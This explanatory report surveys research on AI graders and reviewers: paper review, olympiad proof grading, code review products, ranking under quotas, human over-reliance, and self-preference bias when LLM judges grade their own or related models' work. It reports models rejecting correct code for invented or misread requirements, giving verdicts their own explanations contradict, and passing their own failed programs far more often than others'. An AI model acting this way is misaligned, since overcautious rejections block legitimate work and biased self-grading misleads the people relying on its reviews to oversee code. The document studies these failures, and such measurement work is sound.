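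A conference also cannot reject every paper in which the reviewer finds a fault, because it would then reject nearly all of them. Nguyen and colleagues compared papers that had done well on measures such as citations, awards and review scores with papers that had done badly. Their best system made about 16 comments on each strong paper and 22 on each weak one. When a strong paper was paired with a weak one, the weak paper drew more comments 83% of the time, so the number of comments helps to rank papers.

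Many of those comments may be correct, since published papers contain real faults. For most systems, Zubeldia and colleagues judged fewer than 10% of the flags raised on papers with no planted errors to be clearly false. They call this the false positive rate, but it is a share of the flags, not of the good papers, so it doesn't directly measure false rejections. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The checking was automated, and for mathematics it used a component of one of the reviewers being tested, so these figures are approximate.

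### Finding the first unjustified step

A proof grader has a narrower task than a paper reviewer. It has to find the first step that does not follow from what comes before. One such step is enough to fail the proof, because everything after it may depend on it.

Suppose a model has to prove that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards. It checks 0 to 39, correctly finds a prime each time, and concludes that the pattern continues. That conclusion is unjustified. It is also false, since *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

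Most flawed olympiad proofs are harder to reject than this one. The question usually gives a true statement to prove, so good and bad attempts end with the same line and the grader can't just check the answer. Most steps in a fluent wrong proof are valid, and the fault is often a missing argument, like the deletions in Litvak's papers. A capable grader may fill in the missing argument without noticing that the author never gave it. Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' mistakes are especially hard to spot.

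Early attempts at automatic proof grading went badly. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and few scored above 5%. Model graders given the marking scheme and a correct solution still awarded the failed proofs far too many marks.

Graders improved within months. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, found that models could reliably flag incorrect olympiad proofs, including subtly incorrect ones, but were poor at assigning partial credit. The automatic proof grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) produced scores that had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with human experts' scores. A grader with a high correlation can still be lenient, because adding a mark to every proof would not change the correlation. More reassuringly, *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports that experts graded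 two full runs on 30 hard problems without seeing the automatic scores, and gave scores very similar to the automatic ones.

The last two graders had model solutions and detailed marking schemes. Petrov and colleagues' graders also had a solution and a scheme, so better models probably explain much of the improvement. Giving the exact mark is still difficult. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) treated each possible mark as an option and used a method for choosing which to investigate next. This improved a standard measure of agreement with expert marks by 26.4% over the previous best grader, so that grader had been well short of matching the experts.

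Research mathematics is a harder test because there is often no reference solution to compare with. In *LemmaBench*, human experts confirmed 67% to 83% of the proofs that a model judge had passed, so between a sixth and a third of its passes were wrong. The judge could still have rejected most of the wrong proofs. If 10 of every 100 proofs were right and the judge passed all 10, it would also have passed 2 to 5 of the 90 wrong ones, rejecting about 95% or more.

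*LemmaBench* also tried a stricter method, in which the judge checked each step and passed a proof only if it found every step correct. This judge tended to reject proofs for imprecision that a human would ignore. Under this rule, if a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about a third of correct 20-step proofs.

A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and fluent writing makes no difference to the result. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original claim. For ordinary written proofs, developers can train dedicated verifiers, which a later section covers.

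Human graders also find proofs easier to judge than papers. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges marked fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain. This figure measures doubt, so it isn't directly comparable with the 23% for NeurIPS committees, which measures disagreement. The judges also had instructions on how many omissions a correct proof could contain. Given that standard, whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on the other submissions.

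### Ranking under a quota

A conference has limited places, so whether a paper is accepted depends partly on the other submissions. The organisers can rank the papers and accept a fixed share from the top, which forces even a lenient grader to reject the rest.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, compared ways of producing such a ranking, mostly with GPT-4o-mini reading only titles and abstracts. Direct rating asks the model to score each paper from 1 to 10. Elo rating, which comes from chess, shows it two papers and asks which is better. The expected result for paper A against paper B depends on their current ratings, *R*:

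expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

The actual result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. A's rating then changes by 32 times the difference between the actual and expected results. Beating an equally rated paper earns 16 points, and beating one rated 400 points higher earns about 29.

Direct rating and Elo ranked 232 ICLR papers about equally well (their rank correlations with human scores were 0.42 and 0.41, respectively). But when Huang and Zhou rejected every paper that a method scored below 6, they rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6 using direct rating, and 66.4% using Elo. 97% of the direct ratings were between 6 and 8. The Elo ratings were more spread out, partly because the experimenters had stretched them to fill the scale from 1 to 10.

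Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions. Reviewers had put 59.5% of these below the line, and Huang and Zhou set each method's threshold to reject the same share. The table gives the rates derived from their agreement figures.

| Rule | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating, reject scores below 6 | 0.5% | Below 0.5% |
| Direct rating, reject the lowest 59.5% | 64% | 53% |
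| Elo rating, reject the lowest 59.5% | 63% | 55% |
| Reject 59.5% at random | 59.5% | 59.5% |

The quota raised the catch rate of direct rating from almost nothing to 64%, but random rejection would have caught nearly as many. The quota produced the right number of rejections without making the model any better at choosing which papers to reject. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model and saw only abstracts, so a stronger model that reads full papers should gain more from the same quota.

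Comparisons may still have advantages. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) found that they identified high-impact papers much better than ratings did. This may conflict with Huang and Zhou because impact and reviewers' scores are different targets. Comparisons also separate papers that a coarse scale leaves tied. Of the 232 papers, 87 shared the top direct rating, so filling a quota of 20 would have meant choosing among them arbitrarily. Averaging several direct ratings is another remedy, and with five per paper the rank correlation rose to 0.48. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) argues that comparisons are also less sensitive to changes of model, a problem that a later section illustrates with research proposals.

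A quota cannot correct a bad ranking, even one that humans produced. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR 2027 with 40,458 papers and reviewers who disagreed as much as the real ones did. They defined a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' opinions had in common, and accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings. Of the accepted papers, 41% were not in the top 32% by quality, and because the number of places was fixed, each one displaced a paper that was. When new reviewers rated the same papers, only 47% of those accepted in the first run were accepted again, compared with 32% for random selection.

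More reviews would help only a little. Going from about three reviews per paper to 3.9 would raise the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance from 58.5% to 60.8%, and would take about 50 more working years of reviewers' time. These figures come from a model fitted to first-round ratings and leave out anything reviewers learn from authors' replies.

A quota also passes the same share of submissions however many are sound, so it rejects sound work when nearly everything is sound and passes bad work when nearly everything is bad. A 32% quota on the proofs in *LemmaBench* would pass at least 19 wrong proofs in every 100, even if the grader ranked them perfectly.

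## Code review: rejecting correct code and raising false alarms

Programming teams normally expect to merge most of their changes, unlike conferences, which reject most submissions. A code reviewer that wrongly rejects even a modest share of good changes therefore creates a lot of extra work, and engineers may learn to ignore it.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested whether models can recognise correct code without running it. They took more than 700 short Python tasks from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks and from QuixBugs, a set of algorithms with known bugs. For every task, they paired a correct program with a buggy one. Five models read the written requirement and one program at a time, and judged whether the program met it.

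Jin and Chen used three prompts. In the shortest, they asked only for a yes or no. In the next, they also asked for a brief explanation. In the longest, they asked for a yes or no and then, if the answer was no, for an explanation and a corrected program.

GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs with the yes-or-no prompt, 58.5% when it also had to explain its verdict, and 73.2% when it had to explain its verdict and repair the code. On MBPP the three rates were 35.9%, 74.1% and 87.9%. With the yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o passed 2.4% of the buggy programs in HumanEval and 3.7% in MBPP. It passed almost none with the longer prompts.

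The table compares the shortest and longest prompts on HumanEval for all five models. As before, *d′* measures how well a model tells good code from bad, and a negative *c* means the model rejects readily.

| Model | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% → 73% | 2.4% → 0% | 2.6 → undefined | −0.7 → undefined |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% → 36% | 2.4% → 0.6% | 2.6 → 2.9 | −0.7 → −1.1 |
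| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% → 34% | 8.5% → 5.5% | 2.0 → 2.0 | −0.4 → −0.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% → 49% | 6.7% → 4.9% | 1.9 → 1.7 | −0.6 → −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% → 84% | 17% → 6% | 0.8 → 0.5 | −0.6 → −1.3 |

The longer prompt mostly shifted the threshold for Claude, Gemini and Mistral. They rejected more programs, both correct and buggy, and became little or no better at telling them apart. GPT-4o's *d′* can't be calculated for the longest prompt because the model missed no bugs. A shift in threshold alone could explain its results too, since a judge that kept a *d′* of 2.6 while rejecting 73% of correct programs would pass fewer than one buggy program in 1,000. Besides shifting its threshold, Llama became worse at telling correct programs from buggy ones.

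The order of the output supports this reading. The longer prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the model could not use its written explanation to reach a better verdict, and the instructions alone made it stricter. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a similar effect in newer models, which falsely rejected more code with longer instructions but were no more accurate.

However, asking a model for more than a verdict doesn't always make it stricter. When Mistral had to explain its verdicts, its false rejections on HumanEval fell from 36% to 31% and its false acceptances rose from 7% to 15%. False rejections also fell and false acceptances rose on MBPP. Asking for a repair on top of the explanation had a more consistent effect, raising false rejections on all three benchmarks for every model except Llama.

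Small differences in these figures deserve little weight. Jin and Chen report that Claude wrongly rejected 36% of HumanEval programs under the longest prompt in one experiment and 46% in another. GPT-4o's shift between the shortest and longest prompts is far larger than that. On HumanEval, it caught four buggy programs with the longest prompt that it had missed with the shortest, but it also rejected 77 more correct ones. Half of the programs in the test were buggy. If only 10% had been, there would have been about 170 extra false rejections for each extra bug caught.

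*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem using its own prompt, which told the model to consider edge cases, classify the code and correct it if necessary. GPT-4o rejected 58% of the 164 correct HumanEval solutions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 33%. On a mixture of correct and incorrect AI-written programs, GPT-4o was again more likely than Gemini to reject correct code, and Gemini was more likely to pass incorrect code.

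Data from Cihan and colleagues suggest that a false rejection can lead an author to break working code. They regard false rejection as the lesser problem because it mainly inconveniences the author, whereas a false acceptance puts a bug into the product. But the models also proposed replacement code, and GPT-4o's replacements failed the tests for about 10% of the correct solutions. It had been told to return correct code unchanged, so most of these failures probably came from the 58% of correct solutions that it had rejected. An author who trusted those rejections and used its replacements would have broken working code roughly one time in six.

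### Invented faults

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections by the main reason given.

| Reason for rejecting a correct program | Share |
|---|---|
| The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 48.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the task never stated | 14.1% |
| The code mishandles a boundary, for example by being off by one | 13.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the model misread | 11.7% |
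| All other reasons | 12.8% |

The models mostly made false claims about what the code would do, and rarely complained about style or speed. Many claims in the largest group came without an example input that would make the program fail, so a reader could not easily check them. Jin and Chen suggest requiring the reviewer to quote the requirement the code breaks and to give a concrete input that shows the failure. Requiring a quote would also help with invented requirements, since the reviewer would have nothing to quote.

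Some of these rejections may be defensible. The requirements are short, and a correct solution may follow only one of several reasonable interpretations. A model that rejected the solution because it applied another interpretation would count as wrong, although a human reviewer might have raised the same question.

The explanations also don't always match the verdicts. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict. In 93% of GPT-4o's own contradictions, it rejected code that its explanation described as correct. In 88% of Gemini's, it passed the code while describing a fault. A tool that reads only Gemini's verdicts would miss those warnings, though some of them would be false.

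A model can correctly reject a program and still misdiagnose the bug. When models rightly rejected buggy programs, their explanations described the symptom correctly at least 91% of the time, but named the right type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. The bug-type scores may slightly understate the models' accuracy. In one example, a function for counting digits stopped its loop at 12 instead of 0. The model pointed to that condition, but its answer counted as a mismatch because it described the fault as missing logic rather than a wrong value.

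### Testing the objection

When a reviewer proposes a repair, a computer can check whether the code needed it. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs both the original program and the proposed repair, using the benchmark's tests and extra tests written by GPT-4o. If both versions pass and behave identically, the repair was unnecessary and the filter overturns the rejection. It also overturns the rejection if only the original passes. If only the repair passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's own tests and has the model judge again, up to twice.

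Averaged over the five models, the filter cut false rejections from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose by at most 2.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that running code can correct a reviewer that reports faults that don't exist. The results probably overstate the benefit in practice, because the filter used the benchmark's own tests, and a team with tests that thorough would have less need for a model reviewer. On QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow, the filter let through more bugs.

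### How strict and lenient results fit together

GPT-4o looked strict on HumanEval with Jin and Chen's shortest prompt (*d′* 2.6, *c* −0.7) but lenient on Moon and colleagues' Python programs (*d′* about 1.4, *c* about +0.35). Both studies had the model judge whether a program was correct, so much of the difference probably comes from the programs. HumanEval's buggy programs are short functions with a planted fault, which may be easy to spot, and its requirements are so brief that a model can assume more than they state.

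A strict judge's measured accuracy also depends on the share of bad items in the test set. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o was right about 63% of the time on HumanEval, where half the programs were buggy. With the same error rates, its accuracy would be 32% on a set with 7.5% bad items, like the one Jain and colleagues used.

The judges were also doing different jobs. Those in Jain and colleagues' study decided whether someone else's criticism of a program was valid, so passing a bad item meant agreeing with a mistaken criticism. Jin and Chen's models produced mistaken criticisms themselves. Both results could arise because models too readily believe that a claimed fault is real. Neither study tested this, and it would not explain why Moon and colleagues' judges passed so many broken programs. Still, the difference in tasks means that "lenient" and "strict" are not fixed traits of a model,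 so a developer has to measure both error rates on the actual task, with the prompt that the reviewer will use.

### OpenAI's trained reviewer

OpenAI trained a code reviewer specifically to raise fewer false alarms. Earlier systems usually saw only the diff, the list of lines that a change adds or removes. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training GPT-5 for code review improved the results further. Better information also reduced both missed problems and false alarms in Ghafouri's clinical judges. CriticGPT, an earlier OpenAI model described in a later section, was designed for simpler tasks.

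With a small thinking budget, OpenAI's reviewer already caught a large share of the known serious bugs, and a bigger budget mainly reduced false alarms. GPT-4o behaved differently in Jin and Chen's tests, but it had to justify a verdict it had already given, while OpenAI's reviewer can investigate before it comments.

OpenAI wants a comment to appear only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. Trębacz and colleagues write the net value of a finding as:

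*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranging this gives the lowest probability of being correct at which a comment is worth posting:

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If a real bug would take an hour to fix later, the comment is worth posting when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would take only 10 minutes, the chance must be at least 75%. For a problem that would take 5 minutes, the chance must be 100%, and even then the comment saves no time overall. This is why Trębacz and colleagues say that accurate remarks about style can do more harm than good.

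The formula treats each comment separately, but OpenAI chose precision over recall (the catch rate) mainly because engineers stop reading a reviewer that makes too many unhelpful comments.

Developers change the code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests, compared with 46% on those that Codex wrote. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on AI-written code, although it may be slightly less accurate there. Developers could also be less willing to act on comments about code they didn't write, and these figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. When the researchers reduced the reviewer's thinking budget, its catch rate for known bugs fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code, which also suggests that AI-written code is harder to review.

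OpenAI trains its coding models with a different checker from the reviewer that engineers use. The training checker is allowed more false alarms, and it can use extra information about the task to enforce instructions precisely. The reviewer that engineers use often has to infer what the author meant from an incomplete description, the situation in which Jin and Chen's models invented requirements. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a coding model trained to satisfy a checker may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code, which could frustrate users and make the code harder to review.

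### Catching more bugs by reporting more

Newer AI reviewers catch many more bugs, but it is less clear how many false alarms they raise. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested review agents on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had found about half of the bugs before the changes were merged. The agents ranked their findings by severity, and three LLMs judged by majority vote whether a finding matched the known bug.

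| Model | Findings per review | Bug is the top finding | Bug in top three | Bug in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 37% | 54% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 39% | 55% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42% | 63% | 72% |

The share of bugs that appeared in the top five findings rose by 24 percentage points from Opus 4.6 (February 2026) to Opus 5 (July 2026), but the share ranked first rose by only 6 points. Opus 4.6 reported too few findings to fill five places, so part of Opus 5's advantage comes from reporting nearly three times as many. Prompting GPT-5.6 Sol for more comprehensive reviews similarly raised its catch rate by about 5 points and its number of findings by about half.

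Only one finding in each review needs to match the known bug. The others could be real but unrecorded bugs, trivial remarks or false alarms. The benchmark doesn't distinguish them, so it can't show whether Opus 5 would meet OpenAI's standard for precision. Ranking the findings partly addresses the trade-off. Of the known bugs that the models found, 89% were among their top three findings, so a tool could search widely and show engineers only the top findings.

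Catch rates were up to 25.5 percentage points lower on 800 changes from two large private repositories at one company than on the open-source set. In the private repositories, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source set, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. Large changes and changes intended to fix another bug were also harder to review.

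The agents, which ran on six leading models, opened the file containing the bug in 96% of runs and commented on that file in 80%, but identified the bug in only 56%. They sometimes accepted the author's claims about the code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because the author had written, in both a code comment and the description of the change, that it worked as intended. Running the code might have exposed mistakes like this, but agents ran code in only about 8% of their turns.

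### What review products may do

Most code-review products began as tools for commenting on code. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service that labels each finding as important, minor or already present before the change. The service always reports a neutral result to GitHub, so it neither approves nor blocks a change, but customers can write a rule that blocks merging when it reports an important bug. They can also limit the number of minor comments, or require the service to cite a specific line as evidence for a claim about behaviour. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with the service. This figure doesn't measure how often the comments are correct.

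Bugbot, the reviewer made by the AI code editor company Cursor, also reports a neutral result by default when it finds a problem. Where the option is available, an organisation can make unresolved findings count as a failed check, which can block a merge. Cursor has also introduced agents that can approve a pull request when it meets conditions the team has written, according to a copy of its documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026). These agents can consider Bugbot's findings.

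GitHub has changed its position on approval. In about 2025, *Code review in the age of AI* argued that developers would always make the final decision to merge. In September 2026, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced that Copilot's approvals could count towards the number a repository requires. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain files, and new changes to the code cancel the approval. A person may still press the merge button, but where a project requires one approval, Copilot's could replace the only independent human review.

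According to GitHub, a person who asks Copilot to write a change can't provide the required approval for it. But since August 2026, Copilot has been able to review pull requests that its own coding agent wrote (GitHub, 2026). The next section covers the problems with this.

Missed bugs matter more when a reviewer can approve code than when it can only comment. A false alarm in a comment wastes a few minutes of someone's time, and a person may still catch a bug the reviewer missed. If the reviewer can approve the code, that bug may go straight into the product. A reviewer tuned like OpenAI's stays silent about faults it is unsure of, which is sensible for comments but too lenient if silence counts as approval. A reviewer that can approve code therefore needs a separate, stricter threshold for approval. GitHub gives a separate assessment of whether a change is ready to approve, so it could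 set different thresholds for comments and approvals. Yang and colleagues conclude that current agents should work without human review only on narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm.

### What developers do with the comments

The largest independent field study, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), suggests that developers ignore most of the changes AI reviewers propose. It analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. The AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions. Developers adopted AI suggestions about defects no more often than AI suggestions for general improvements, so minor complaints don't explain the gap.

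An ignored suggestion is not necessarily a false alarm. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had not adopted.

| Reason for not adopting the suggestion | Share |
|---|---|
| It was incorrect or would have broken the code | 28.7% |
| The developer fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| It was unnecessary, or the code already handled the problem | 16.4% |
| The developer said the problem was fixed, but no matching change appeared | 11.2% |
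| The developer preferred another approach or style | 10.2% |
| The developer postponed it, or the reason was unclear | 9.5% |

If this sample were typical, about 38% of all the AI suggestions would have been wrong or unnecessary. But it may well not be typical, because it came from conversations in which someone had replied, and about 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended without a reply. The true share could be lower if developers reply mainly when they disagree, or higher if they silently ignore the worst suggestions.

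These figures are much worse than OpenAI's 46% and 53%, but the two sources measured different things. Trębacz and colleagues counted comments that led the author to change the code, while Zhong and colleagues counted only suggestions whose proposed code ended up in the merged version, so fixing the same bug another way did not count. Zhong and colleagues also combined 16 products, some of them older and less precise. The field data support OpenAI's concern about noise, but they can't show which product has the lowest false alarm rate.

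Developers may adopt suggestions that aren't good. On average, the AI suggestions they adopted increased the size and complexity of the code more than the human suggestions they adopted. The increases were small, and some of the added code may have been needed to handle a real problem.

### Trusting a clean review

False alarms lead people to ignore a reviewer, while a run of good reviews may lead them to trust it too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of over-reliance on automated advice. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, such as a mistaken request to change correct code. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because a team may treat the absence of comments as a guarantee of safety.

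A clean review is useful evidence that a change has no serious bug, but it is not a guarantee. Suppose 10% of changes contain a serious bug, and the reviewer flags 72% of those and 20% of the sound changes. Of the changes it does not flag, 3.7% still contain a serious bug. If it catches only half of the bugs, which may be closer to the truth in a large private repository, the figure is 6.5%.

People and AI reviewers also miss different bugs. In Yang and colleagues' open-source tests, Claude Opus 5 caught 72% of the known bugs, and combining its top five findings with what human reviewers had caught raised the total to 82%. If people stopped looking carefully because they trusted the AI, the team would lose those 10 points. The real loss could be larger or smaller, because the test includes only bugs that someone eventually found, and people might catch different bugs with an AI review in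 front of them.

Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers received LLM-written reviews. The reviews drew their attention to particular places in the code. The developers found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time and felt no more confident. An AI review can therefore change what people look at, even when they still check the code themselves.

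Evidence from everyday work is less clear. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) discusses research suggesting that reviewers become less vigilant and approve AI-written code because it is readable or passes its tests. But it notes that studies using much of the same data reach opposite conclusions about review effort and acceptance. A quick merge may mean the reviewer barely looked, or it may mean the change was simple and the reviewer was rightly confident.

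One possible remedy is to have people judge for themselves before they see the AI's judgement. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance in AI-assisted decisions. For code review, that would mean hiding the AI's comments until a person has finished a first pass, which would lose some of the time the tool was supposed to save. A team could reserve this for changes where a missed bug would be serious.

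## Grading one's own work and that of related models

Graders often review work from the same model or a related one, as Copilot and OpenAI's code reviewer do. This is a problem if the grader has self-preference, meaning it tends to favour its own or its model family's output more than the quality warrants.

Suppose a judge compares 100 of its own answers with another model's and prefers its own 70 times. If its answers are better in 70 cases, it may have no bias. If they are better in only 50, it has given itself at least 20 undeserved wins. Even those may come from ordinary errors rather than bias, because a judge that can't solve a question might accept the same wrong answer from any model.

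Early studies could not separate these explanations. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng fine-tuned models in ways that changed how well they recognised their own news summaries. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them. This suggested that recognition causes the preference, but summaries have no answer key, so it was hard to tell how much of the preference was undeserved.

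### Deserved and undeserved votes

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs, all of which have checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. To separate deserved from undeserved votes, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

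In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such pairs, the judge's answer is correct in 900, and it votes for itself in 870 of those. In the other 100, its answer is wrong, but it still votes for itself in 60. Its votes for itself are therefore correct 94% of the time (870 of 930), but this mostly reflects how good the judge is at the task. Its 60% false acceptance rate for its own wrong answers matters more for a grader.

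The strongest judge on the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B, deserved about 97% of its votes for itself. When it was wrong and its opponent was right, it chose itself 86% of the time, as an unweighted average over seven opponents. The rate was 100% against the five weaker opponents, which were seldom right when Qwen was wrong, and about 50% against GPT-4o and Mistral Small. Across judges, models that were better at the task also judged more accurately overall, but they tended to choose their own answers more often when those answers were wrong.

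Open-ended questions have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority verdict of three other models instead. It defines self-preference as the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate those answers get from the three models. For example, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, but the three models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so its measured self-preference was −2.2 percentage points.

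On a sample of 100 questions, the outside models and human annotators gave similar overall win rates (66% and 63%) but agreed on only 74% of the individual questions. Differences of a few points between a judge and the outside models are therefore weak evidence of bias.

Small models can look extremely biased by this measure even if they vote at random. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points, while Qwen2.5-14B scored only 2.1. A model that votes at random gives itself about 50% of the wins. If its answers deserve to win 8% of the time, which is plausible for a tiny model facing a 70B one, it will score 42 points without favouring itself.

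### A control for hard questions

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) added a control for this kind of error. The researchers measured how strongly a judge voted for its own answer on questions where that answer was wrong or worse than a rival's. They then replaced it with another model's bad answer to the same question and measured the vote again.

Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answer 50 times in 100, and for another model's wrong answer 45 times in 100. It would have made 45 of those 50 mistakes whoever wrote the answer, so only the other 5 can come from favouring itself.

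The table gives some of their results. The third column follows from the other two figures in each row.

| Judge and task | Vote for its own bad answer | Vote for another model's bad answer | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54% | 34% | +20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 33% | 38% | −5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65% | 42% | +23 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended requests | 50% | 50% | 0 |
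| Qwen2.5-32B, open-ended requests | 22% | 10% | +12 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | 67% | −18 |

On average, the control removed about 90% of the self-preference measured by the original methods. Counting each judge's result on one set of tasks as a finding, only 51% of the original findings stayed statistically significant. The rest are not all false. For example, Qwen2.5-7B still favoured itself by 9 points in mathematics, but the result narrowly missed significance, with only 29 wrong answers to test.

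The control also reverses the conclusion about size. Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers that Chen, Wang and colleagues had collected, and found that Qwen2.5-0.5B treated its own worse answers the same as other models' worse answers, while the 14B and 32B versions favoured their own by 9 and 12 points. Larger judges make fewer mistakes than small ones, but a larger share of those mistakes favour their own answers.

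On news summaries, the task that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both judged their own worse summaries more harshly than worse summaries by other models. GPT-5.2 decided which summaries were worse, so this finding depends on one model's judgment. It also doesn't refute the fine-tuning result, because training could still raise or lower a judge's preference for itself even if that preference started out negative.

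The method assumes that the two bad answers are about equally easy to reject. Roytburg and colleagues matched them only on losing to the same rival answer, so one could be much more convincing than the other. If the replacement came from the judge's own family, subtracting it would also hide any bias towards that family.

### Answers of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of wrong answers by comparing answers that seemed equally good. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs that included its own answer, and a vote for its own answer counted only if it chose that answer whichever came first. The researchers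 took the rate of these votes and subtracted the rate at which the judge chose a given answer when both came from other models.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of these pairs. It chose other models' answers 43.4% of the time, so its self-preference was 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers 19.3% of the time and other models' answers 42.2% of the time, a bias of 22.9 points against itself. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured themselves and nine significantly favoured others.

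These differences are large, but the measure of equal quality is rough. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on the average answer, twice the gap allowed between answers that counted as equal. Some of the apparent self-preference could therefore be a correct preference for a better answer.

The subtraction also removes less than Yang, Hu and colleagues suggest. Each pair of other models' answers counts in both directions, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge keeps its choice when the order is swapped. Subtracting it corrects for judges whose choices change with the order, but not for a judge that favors numbered lists and also writes them. Whether that counts as self-preference depends partly on the definition, but it will distort a ranking either way.

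### Pass-or-fail verdicts

Most reviewers and approval gates judge one piece of work at a time, without comparing it to another. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this kind of grading in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 coding problems, and each model then judged all twelve models' programs against 5,685 test conditions. Running the tests showed which judgments were correct. The table shows false acceptance rates for seven of the judges.

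| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 1.9% | 97% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 20% | 3.3% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 17% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 22% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 51% | 77% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6% | 8% | 65% |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and also the most uneven, passing its own failures 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this because the mistakes were few. GPT-5's programs failed only 337 tests, and it wrongly passed 128 of those failures. If it also passed all its correct work, about 2% of its approvals of its own work would be wrong.

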